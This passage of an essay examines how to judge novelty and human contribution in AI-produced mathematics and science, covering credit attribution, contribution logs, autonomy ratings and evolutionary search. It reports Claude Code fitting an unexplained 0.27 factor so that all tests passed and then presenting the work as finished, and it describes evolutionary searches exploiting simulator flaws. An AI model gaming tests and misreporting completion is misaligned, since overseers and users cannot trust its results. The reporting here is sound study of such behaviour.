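Laboratory science has had similar disputes. Phage-inducible islands are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread between cells inside the shells of viruses. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a team of Gemini agents that proposes hypotheses, suggested that one family of islands reaches many species of bacteria by picking up tails from different viruses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion in experiments it had not yet published, but the system had access to the group's 2023 paper on how these islands take viral tails. The co-scientist still had to infer that a wider choice of tails would explain the islands' spread, but this was a smaller step than coming up with the whole idea.

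A judge can read a theorem's statement and search for earlier versions, but must establish what a laboratory has made before checking whether anyone made it earlier. In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, announced that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials. They thought many of the samples were known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, and that the developers had misidentified these as new compounds with ordered arrangements. The developers stood by the work.

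### Ideas that nobody had published

A literature search also misses ideas that exist only in private conversations. Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and a colleague had spent months talking to ChatGPT about the matching of expanders. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom asked whether his sessions had contributed to the non-sofic proof. In correspondence quoted in The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, he asked OpenAI whether the conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model as it worked. An OpenAI researcher answered, "that did not happen." Thom later called this answer misleading because it gave no evidence and did not address the two possibilities separately. He has not shown that OpenAI used his conversations, and his published work could have been enough to lead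 Astra to the same approach.

The question came up again a month later, when OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speed in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related problems and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI wrote in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI went further the next day, saying that Buckmaster's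 prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI points out that the two sets of proofs differ significantly, which is some evidence against copying. But only the company can inspect its training records and logs, so an outside judge has to either trust the company or leave the question of copying open.

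### Judging novelty claim by claim

The sphere-packing proof contains a new theorem and an old step, so a single verdict of "new" or "not new" would be wrong about one of them. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClaimNov, which checks each claim separately. A language model reads a research proposal, picks out up to four claims, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. ClaimNov then finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, and the model rates on a five-point scale how fully each one covers the proposal's claim. A stronger model reviews all the matches and passes or rejects the proposal.

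To test ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues disguised 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals and placed each original among up to 19 related papers. ClaimNov rejected 97% of the disguised proposals. It wrongly rejected 1.5% of 400 machine-generated ideas that did not appear in earlier papers and that researchers later carried out at least in part. In another test, Liu and colleagues added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 apparently new ideas. ClaimNov kept 91 of these, and the best existing check kept 76.

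The test was easier than real use, because the disguised paper's original was always in a small pool. ClaimNov also reads only the titles and abstracts of earlier papers, so it could easily miss Miller's Mellin transform, which is in the fifth section of the 2016 paper. A list of old and new claims also doesn't show how hard it was to connect them.

### Removing a source

Another way to trace an idea is to ask whether the output would change if a particular source were missing. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study a precise version of this question that Livni and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose a model can consult a folder of documents and returns a text together with a list of the documents it credits. Take any one document. Let P be the distribution of the model's outputs on the occasions when it does not credit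 that document, and let Q be the distribution with the document removed from the folder. The model satisfies counterfactual credit attribution if, for every set of outputs E,

P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ,

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged, where ε and δ are small numbers. In other words, when the model leaves a document off its list, it should behave almost as if the document had not been there. A document that the model always credits is exempt. A model could therefore pass by crediting everything, so the list is useful only if it is short.

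Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Cohen and Zhang prove that working out the credit for each token and merging the lists can fail. Their example has one document and a model that writes two letters. The first letter is *a* in, say, 1% of cases and *b* in the rest, whether or not the document is in the folder. After *b*, the model always writes *a*, and it credits the document if it is there. After *a*, the model always writes *b* if the folder is empty. If the document is present, it writes *a* half the time, crediting the document, and *b* the other half, without crediting it.

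Each letter passes the test by itself, but the complete text does not. With the document in the folder, the only text the model writes without giving credit is *ab*. With an empty folder, it writes *ab* 1% of the time and *ba* 99% of the time. The times it gives no credit are an unrepresentative sample, so they don't show what the model would have done without the document.

Adding credit to a finished model is also hard. Cohen and Zhang consider a program that can query the model but must not change the distribution of texts the model produces. When δ is zero, the program in the worst case either needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text or credits some document far more often than necessary.

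A rougher method is already practical. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave language models eight papers and asked for research ideas. They removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each token of the idea it had already written. They scored the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan separately. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two papers accounted for the top scores on all four parts. But the order of the papers distorted the scores. Even after shuffling, the paper shown first received 21.7% to 34.5% of the attribution, when an equal share would be 12.5%. The method also keeps the wording of the idea fixed, so it can't show whether the model would have reached the same idea in other words without a given paper.

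Any test that removes one source at a time can miss an idea that appears in several. If two papers contain the same lemma, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. These tests also cover only the documents that people supply when they use the model. To test the effect of a paper in the training data, a developer would have to retrain the model without it or estimate what the retrained model would do.

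### Cutoff dates and audits

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model only on work from before a certain date and testing whether it finds something that people discovered later. Since training a large model is expensive, researchers usually test an existing model on newer material. Wang and colleagues gave papers from 2026 to models released in 2025, and Liu and colleagues used judge models whose training had ended before March 2026.

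A training cutoff makes it unlikely that the model memorised a paper published after it. It does not rule out earlier drafts, talks or private conversations, and it is little help in judging how much of the idea was already in older work. Search tools can also make the date irrelevant. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, could read a stored copy of the internet. Feng and colleagues did not claim that their model had never seen the 2025 Olympiad problem it solved, because the problem had been public for six months by then.

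The remaining method is to have people who know the field look for earlier work before the result is announced. Miller's objection suggests that this can take little effort, since one web search would have found his paper. Problem 397 shows that specialists may still look in the wrong place, because few would think to check a school competition for the answer to a research question.

An audit also depends on how the proof is written up. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, examined another of the ten August proofs and complained that it explained routine preparation at length but introduced its crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar. OpenAI published narratives in which the model reconstructs how each proof came together. These can help an auditor find the important steps, but they aren't a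 record of where the ideas came from, because the model wrote them afterwards.

### Whether recombining known ideas counts

Scientific American describes the non-sofic proof as ideas from the literature pasted together, and attributes the model's success to patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound leap. If recombining existing ideas does not count as novelty, much recent machine mathematics is not new, but neither is much of what people do. Boden counted combining familiar ideas as a form of creativity.

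The Navier–Stokes work allows a more direct comparison because, as Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI and the pair of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster acknowledged the debt and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge also used language models, so their work is not purely human, but nobody concludes that their debt to the earlier strategy makes their theorems old. The same debt should not stop OpenAI's results from counting as new.

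A fairer test is what it took to combine the parts. Kun's theorem gives many separate expanders, but the Kun–Thom theorem needs a single one, so the two theorems alone do not prove the result. The argument that matches the pieces was Astra's own contribution. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The case for novelty would be much weaker if combining the theorems had been routine for anyone with both papers.

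It can be hard to tell from a finished proof whether combining existing methods was routine. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues cite a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. But experts had not expected those methods to be enough. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

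The same standard should apply to people and machines when they fail to give credit. Miller observes that an academic who announces a stunning result while passing off lesser details as original gets both the recognition and the embarrassment. By that standard, Astra gets credit for the sphere-packing bound but not for the Mellin transform, and the embarrassment belongs to the people who published the paper. Feng and colleagues insist on human authors for a similar reason, because authors are responsible for attribution as well as correctness. The evidence differs, though, because a mathematician can often say where an idea came from and support that with notes or letters, while a model's account of its sources is unreliable. A judge will therefore more often have to leave the origin of a machine's idea undecided.

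Some recombinations are new because nobody thought them worth trying. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools already existed, but no one had tried this fairly direct approach. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks belief in the conjecture had held people back. She thinks the experts who gathered to analyse the disproof would have found one themselves if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample. That makes the technical work less remarkable, but the decision to look was still part of the discovery. The model deserves credit for that decision only if nobody had prompted it to look for a disproof.

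## Recording what people supplied

A finished disproof does not show whether somebody told the model to look for one, so a judge needs a record of what people did before, during and after the run. Two programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s show how hard it is to reconstruct such a record afterwards.

### AM and Eurisko

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford in 1976. Lenat gave it about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalisations. AM also kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, each with a score for how interesting it was. It repeatedly took the task with the highest score and applied whichever heuristics fitted. The heuristics filled in slots, added tasks to the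 list or defined new concepts.

Once AM had multiplication, it reversed the operation to get the divisors of a number. Using a heuristic for examining extreme cases, it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It could not prove this, because Lenat had given it no means of proving anything. A person at the keyboard could name a new concept or tell AM to concentrate on it.

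In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's claims for AM with the detailed description of the program in his thesis, and found that they did not match well. Lenat had made the procedure sound simple and uniform, but its details were more varied and in places obscure. A reader could not tell how much of a discovery came from general heuristics and how much from code that Lenat had written with that discovery in mind. Lenat kept his source code private, and word that copies had turned up in public archives did not spread until 2023.

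Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue of the journal, conceding that AM had worked because the programming language Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that small changes to one useful function often produce another. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp function and made new concepts by changing those functions slightly. For example, one function tests whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match, then applying the same test to the rest of each list. Without the check on the first items, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. When Lenat tried the same kind of change on heuristics, the new heuristics were nearly always useless. His choice of Lisp, which had looked like a technical detail, was a large human contribution that no list of AM's heuristics would have included.

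Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its own heuristics after Lenat found a better way to represent them. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for the American championship of a Traveller game in which players spend a fixed budget on spaceships. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of which were stationary and lightly armoured and carried many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with much the same strategy, after finding that the rules allowed a player to destroy his own ships.

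Lenat went through Eurisko's output after every twelve hours or so of computing, threw out heuristics he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. In his 1983 account, he credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to the program, and added that neither could have won alone. Claiming the larger share was unusually candid, but nobody can check the percentages. A list of the heuristics he threw out, with his reasons, would have been far more useful.

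### Koza's ratio

John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, proposed a more general measure. In 2003 he and his colleagues defined the artificial-to-intelligence ratio of a method as

ratio = A / I,

where A is what the automated method delivers and I is the intelligence that people supply in applying it to a particular problem. By this standard, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does badly. Its play was excellent, but its engineers and chess advisers had put an enormous amount into it.

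Koza listed what a user of genetic programming had to supply: the variables and basic functions for building programs, a way to score them, the settings for the run, and a rule for when to stop. Turning such a list into a number is much harder. No unit measures both a circuit design and the thought that went into choosing how to score it. Counting hours does not work, since a hint that takes ten seconds to type may contribute more than a week of checking.

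It is also unclear how much of people's work should count towards I. Koza counted only what people supply for the problem at hand, not the work of designing the general method, so Lenat's choice of Lisp might not count. By that rule, a language model's developer could raise the ratio by moving a hint from the prompt into the training data, without making the system any more original. But if everything people wrote in the training data counts towards I, the ratio is close to zero for every language model and can't distinguish one result from another.

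Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, reject percentage splits between people and machines for similar reasons. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different figure. The contributions may also depend on one another. For example, a person may simplify a problem in a way that lets the model supply a lemma, and the rest of the person's proof may then rely on that lemma. The idea behind Koza's ratio is still a useful reminder to look at what went in as well as what came out, though a judge has to settle for describing each.

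### Listing the contributions

People can contribute to a result in at least seven ways.

| Contribution | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Who picked the problem, from what list, and why it seemed suitable | Anthropic's employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis |
| Formulation | The exact problem statement, the representation, and any earlier work that simplified the problem | AlphaEvolve's developers recast matrix multiplication as continuous optimisation |
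| Hints | Any method, reference, partial result or expected answer in the prompt | A prompt tells the model to look for a counterexample |
| Mid-run steering | Every message, restart or change of settings after the run began | Lenat threw out some of Eurisko's heuristics |
| Interpretation | Who saw what an output meant or why it was important | Knuth recognised Claude's "serpentine" pattern as the modular Gray code |
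| Repair | Every correction or simplification, and who found the fault | The authors of a paper on network routing replaced a subroutine in Claude's algorithm |
| Selection | How many problems and runs there were, and who chose what to publish | OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 problems |

The judge should first decide which claim the record is about, because one paper may contain several claims with different histories, and a single label for the whole paper would misdescribe some of them. Tian and Narayanan cite a paper by Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami on the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns the most informative single bit that can be extracted from a string of random bits. AI systems produced the proof for a single bit under Mahdavifar and Beirami's general direction. The paper also extends the question to several bits, and for that part Mahdavifar and Beirami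 chose the constructions and decided what to compute.

Next, the judge collects the raw prompts, outputs and timestamps, and fills in the table from these rather than from anyone's summary. For each entry, it helps to note what the system had produced before the person stepped in and what it did afterwards, because a comment that might be a decisive hint at the start of a run may be harmless at the end if the system has already found the idea.

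A record of what people supplied should show where information is missing. In their survey of recent work in information theory, Tian and Narayanan classify how people formulated the problem, how they worked with the model, how they checked the result and who wrote the explanation. They put an asterisk beside any classification they had to infer and a dash where the public account was too thin. Of the 24 entries, 11 have a dash for how people worked with the model. People formulated the question in every entry, though Tian and Narayanan caution that researchers might be reluctant to admit that an AI system had thought of it.

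### A log of fifteen problems

A detailed log can show where a person helped an AI system. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 57 sessions over 12 working days in which a physicist worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent wrote about 2,100 lines of software for predicting how galaxies cluster and tested its work against an established program. Of the 15 problems Nguyen documented, the agent solved ten by itself, the physicist sped up the solution of two by noticing that quantities were the wrong size, and three needed the physicist's judgement.

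By that count the agent did most of the work, but the three hard problems dominated the project. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. The motion of galaxies blurs a pattern that sound waves left in the early universe, and the amount of blurring depends on the direction an observer looks. The agent's design treated the blurring as the same in all directions, so each correction improved one output and made another worse.

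The physicist first gave a general prompt asking the agent to reconsider whether its design could represent the physics at all. The agent reaffirmed the design and went on adjusting coefficients. Then the physicist told it that the blurring depends on direction and proposed a different way to organise the calculation. The agent implemented this in a single session, and errors fell from 8–86% to roughly 1–2%.

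Two outputs were still slightly off. The agent tried different values of a correction factor, found that 0.27 made every test pass, and submitted the result as finished. The physicist asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory. The number had no meaning in the theory and would have given wrong predictions for a universe with other properties. The correct formula took three lines of code.

A record containing only "the physicist sent the agent several messages" would miss the difference between the two prompts about the design. The general prompt contained no physics and had no visible effect, while the specific one supplied the missing idea. This is some reason to treat encouragement as a smaller contribution than content, though one project cannot establish a rule. Nguyen did not run a version without the hint, and acknowledges that another agent might have reached the same idea by searching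 the established program's code more thoroughly. Claude Code had already found the relevant part of that code but had not connected it to its failing tests.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Few readers will work through 57 sessions of logs, so Feng and colleagues, who built the Aletheia mathematics agent, propose two kinds of summary. The first is a pair of ratings, loosely modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One rating is for autonomy:

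- **H, primarily human:** People produced the core mathematics, and any AI contribution was minor.
- **C, collaboration:** People and AI both contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The other rating is for significance. Level 0 is suitable for a student competition or exercise, and level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a respectable journal. Level 3 would belong in one of the five leading general journals, and level 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. Feng and colleagues deliberately made level 2 very wide to avoid ranking ordinary human papers against one another. They placed none of their own results above it.

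Keeping the two ratings apart prevents a common confusion, since a system can do something trivial alone or something important with a lot of help. The autonomy rating can be hard to apply. Feng and colleagues give an H to a paper on decision problems under uncertainty, partly because its human authors could have supplied the AI's contribution themselves. But they also report that Aletheia's argument gave a better bound than any of the human attempts, including those of the mathematicians who worked on the paper. These mathematicians did not need the better bound for their application, so H may be fair for the paper as a whole, but it seems too low for the bound alone.

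They also give an H to any work in which talking to an AI system led a person to the key idea but the system made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research would not have happened otherwise. The same standard ought to apply in reverse, so a result would stay at level A if a human remark merely prompted the model to think in the right direction. Many critics would find that too generous. People can argue about such cases only if the logs are available.

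The second summary is the human–AI interaction card, a short table of who asked for what and what came back. Feng and colleagues' clearest case is a paper on eigenweights, constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. They rate it A2, and its card has three exchanges:

1. A person asked for the eigenweights of one family of groups, type A. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution using four named techniques.
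2. A person asked for type C. Aletheia adapted the same techniques and was correct again.
3. A person asked for type D, with the same outcome.

The card lists no hints or corrections, and the techniques came from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians whose earlier paper had raised the question. But people still contributed. The three mathematicians formulated the problem and had worked out some examples, someone decided to split the problem by type, and a human author wrote the final paper.

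The card omits some of what happened. The project began with an internal test for AI models that included a smaller version of the problem, whose answer the mathematicians already knew. Early models failed it and a later one succeeded, which encouraged the mathematicians to try the general problem. The eigenweights paper was one of a few successes from that testing, and the models made no progress without help on most of the other problems.

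The scaffold is also missing from the record. Feng and colleagues gave the same three prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which has the same underlying model as Aletheia but not its arrangement of generator, verifier and reviser. Deep Think used about as much computing power and failed all three. Aletheia's builders supplied no mathematics during the run, but the model needed the arrangement they had built, so "without human intervention" is true only of the conversation, not of the whole system.

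The card for a C2-rated paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo describes substantial contributions from both people and AI. The paper is about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two directly connected. Physicists use them to model gas molecules that repel their neighbours. Lee and Seo first asked Deep Think for an inequality, and it gave a fully correct proof. They then asked Aletheia about a harder version with two types of molecule. Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, including objects called dual sets and several key lemmas. Lee and Seo worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs. In some places they kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them independently.

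People usually give a model small technical tasks and keep the strategy for themselves, but here the roles were partly reversed. Someone who read only the finished proofs would credit Lee and Seo with more of the strategy than they supplied.

Even this card needs checking. It lists the first model as Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the accompanying text names Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It also omits that Lee and Seo gave the harder problem to several other models and found only Aletheia's answer useful. Feng and colleagues publish the raw prompts and outputs alongside their cards, so readers can look into such discrepancies. They also assigned the levels to their own work, so a second opinion would be worth having.

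### OpenAI's First Proof entry

First Proof was a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026 to test AI systems. The mathematicians had already solved all ten but had kept the solutions private, except for a sketch of one that was online. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the rules barred people from helping the models.

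OpenAI entered a model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's supervision of the model as limited and lists what staff did. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some proofs, they consulted experts and then asked the model to expand or clarify parts. They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI thought five of its ten proofs were probably correct, after withdrawing its initial confidence in a sixth.

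In terms of the table above, this entry involved hints, steering, repair and selection. The suggested retries are the hardest to assess. A person who tells a model which of its earlier strategies looked fruitful is judging where to search, and that may be the hardest part of solving the problem. The model was also still improving through training, and it solved one problem two days after another. Without a full log, nobody can tell whether a later success came from more training, a staff member's suggestion or luck on another attempt.

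OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. It later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what the staff had done by hand. But The Stack reports that the staff had not kept clear transcripts and had tested their new hands-off method on only one of the proofs. Simulated prompts are useful for trying to repeat the result, but they are a poor substitute for the original messages.

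Google DeepMind's entry was easier to judge. Feng and colleagues pasted the problem statements into Aletheia unchanged and filtered its answers with a prompt they had fixed in advance. They ran two versions, each with a different underlying model. According to most of the experts they consulted, one version solved four of the ten problems, the other solved five, and six were solved by at least one of them. Choosing the better of the two answers to each problem therefore raised the score by one or two problems, without anyone supplying a mathematical idea.

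### One agent, one prompt

OpenAI's October 2026 release seems to mark a complete change. The company says one agent and one prompt produced almost all of the 372 results, which fill 722 manuscripts, whereas it had used about 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier, according to Slashdot. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

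If the statement is accurate, people did not steer most of these runs once they had started, but they could have contributed in any other way. A single prompt can be one sentence or three pages with a promising method and a list of references. The company could also run the same prompt fifty times, keep the one proof that worked, and truthfully describe it as the work of one agent with one prompt.

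The prompts would settle the matter of hints, but OpenAI published them for only ten results, or 2.7% of the total. Suppose all ten turned out to contain nothing except a plain problem statement. If they were a random sample, a simple calculation gives the largest share *p* of prompts with hints that would be consistent with this at the usual 95% level:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.26.

Even if a quarter of the 372 prompts contained hints, a random sample of ten would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. If OpenAI picked the ten because they made good examples, they are even weaker evidence about the rest. Tian and Narayanan examined two manuscripts from the collection and left the entry for how people worked with the model blank for both, because the published procedure was not specific enough.

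The statement also has an important exception. Leech and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, the result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. This result is one of the most remarkable in the collection, and readers who remember the release mainly for that proof may wrongly assume that it also took one agent and one prompt.

OpenAI's model attempted 4,000 problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also attributes to the company. The failures do not make any of the 372 results less autonomous, but the description "one prompt produced a theorem" suggests that the model was more reliable than it was. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those attempted. Most of the other published results are special cases. If a failed attempt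 used as much computing power as a successful one, the model used closer to 32 hours of thinking per published result than three.

Someone or something also had to separate the 372 from the rest. This took little human judgement where a proof-checking program did it, but where mathematicians read the candidates and chose those that were correct and interesting, they supplied part of what a reader admires in the collection. Some mistakes still got through, and within four days of the release Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. A full record would include who found each fault and whether a person or the model fixed it.

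A week before the release, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had set out what such a record should contain. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. For every result, it asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For a large batch, it also asks them to report how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

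OpenAI consulted the group and followed part of this advice. It published the number of attempts, an improvement on August, when it announced ten results without mentioning how many similar attempts had failed (Willison, 2026). It also published estimates of computing power. But it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Publishing the remaining 362 prompts would support the one-prompt claim more than anything else the company could release.

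### Testimony and incentives

Often the only record of what people supplied is the researchers' own account. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, which settled a question that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

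This is strong testimony because the three were there, understand the mathematics well enough to simplify it, and gave up credit for the kind of idea on which researchers build careers. It puts the main ideas close to level A on Feng and colleagues' scale and makes clear that people repaired and explained the result. It is less specific about the beginning of the process. Even "minimal" intervention can include a short message with a decisive hint, like the physicist's, and the statement gives no count of earlier attempts.

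Researchers can sometimes gain by giving credit to a model. Feng and colleagues, who themselves work with an AI company, observe that people who promote AI have obvious reasons to exaggerate what it can do in mathematics. They add that mathematicians now have a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate AI's part in their own work, because this brings publicity. Since both groups gain from the same exaggeration, they are less likely to check each other. Researchers who fear for their reputations are tempted instead to present a model's idea as their own.

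Admissions that go against a person's interest therefore deserve more weight than that person's other statements. OpenAI had nothing to gain by revealing that its staff had suggested strategies in First Proof, so that part of its account is more credible than the word "limited". The interests of Khanna, Putterman and Song are less clear, but their statement is easier to test. GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available, so anyone with the original prompts could rerun them, as long as the model could not look up the published paper. Outsiders cannot do the same for OpenAI's October results until the company releases the model that produced them.

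## Testing what each part adds in evolutionary search

A record of what people supplied, such as the physicist's hint to Claude Code, does not show whether the result depended on it. To find out what a part adds, researchers have to change it and run the system again. Evolutionary search suits such experiments because its parts are separate pieces of software that they can remove or replace.

### Search without a learned component

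Evolutionary search works like selective breeding:

1. Vary: copy some of the current candidates and change the copies at random, or mix parts of two candidates.
2. Score: have the evaluator measure how well each new candidate meets the objective.
3. Select: keep the candidates with the best scores as parents and discard most of the others.
4. Repeat, often for thousands of generations.

The classical form has no learned component. People write the procedure and the objective, and a random number generator supplies the changes.

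NASA used this method to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how the engineers set up the search. They limited it to wire antennas with four identical arms, and described an arm as a series of instructions, such as adding a piece of wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. The search varied the instructions for one arm, and software added three copies of it to complete the antenna. A simulator then calculated how the antenna would perform, and the engineers combined the results into one score for the search to make as small as possible:

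F = mismatch × gain error × weak spots

Mismatch measures how much of the signal bounces back instead of leaving the antenna. Gain error measures how far the signal strength in various directions is from its target. The weak spot count is the number of directions where the signal strength is below the required minimum.

During the first antenna's flight tests, the mission switched to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to send a signal straight out along its axis, where any design with four identical arms has a blind spot. The engineers changed the design to a single arm, ruled out branches because branching wires had been hard to build accurately, and revised the score. Within a month they had a new antenna, which went into space in March 2006.

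The antenna's unusual shape came from the search, since no engineer drew it. But the engineers chose the search space, and the change of orbit shows how much that choice mattered, because no search among four-armed antennas, however long, could have removed the blind spot.

A pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency on a mock-up of the satellite, while a pair that a contractor had designed by conventional methods reached 38%. This comparison does not isolate what the search added, because the contractor had built a different type of antenna and some of the advantage may come from the engineers' choice of type. A better test comes from NASA's use of two evolutionary algorithms, which described antennas differently and had different objectives. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA built the best antenna from each. Success therefore did not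 depend on the details of one search procedure.

### Winners that exploit a flaw

Evolutionary search often finds something other than what people wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of such surprises, selected as the best of 90 submissions, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated world. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving.

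In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and gave perfect scores to programs that would have been disastrous on a real ship.

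Some surprises involve no flaw. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted to give a six-legged robot many ways of walking in case a leg broke. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They thought it was impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

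The search raised the score in all three cases. The only difference between Feldt's useless brakes and the clever elbow walk is what people wanted. The brakes would have been a success if the aim had been to test the simulator, and they later inspired work on using evolution to find software bugs. Calling a result an exploit therefore doesn't show where it came from.

In Feldt's case, people unknowingly introduced the flaw, and the search discovered that a huge force would trigger it. The decisive information first appeared during the run, which supports crediting the search by the standard of causal origin. The search earns much less credit by the standard of attributability, because its only standing disposition was to raise whatever score the simulator gave, and people had written that in directly. Unlike a network trained on a flawed reward, the search carried no learned goal to its next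 task.

William Punch's team and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, and the next run broke a different law. Correcting a flaw is a simple way to test what it contributed. The first exploit depended on the first flaw, but the tendency to find flaws persisted because it came from the search procedure.

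### Language models that write the variations

In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model takes over the first step. FunSearch produced the bin-packing rule that Duede and Friedman credit to AI. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to the cap set problem. The points in this problem are all the lists of *n* numbers where each number is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*.

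The researchers wrote an evaluator that measures the size of a cap set. They also wrote a short program that builds one by taking the points in order of priority and adding each point that does not complete a line. They left only the priority rule for FunSearch to write, in a loop:

1. The software picks two earlier rules from its database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts both in a prompt, with the worse one first, and the language model writes a new version.
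3. The evaluator tests the new rule, and the software stores it if it works.
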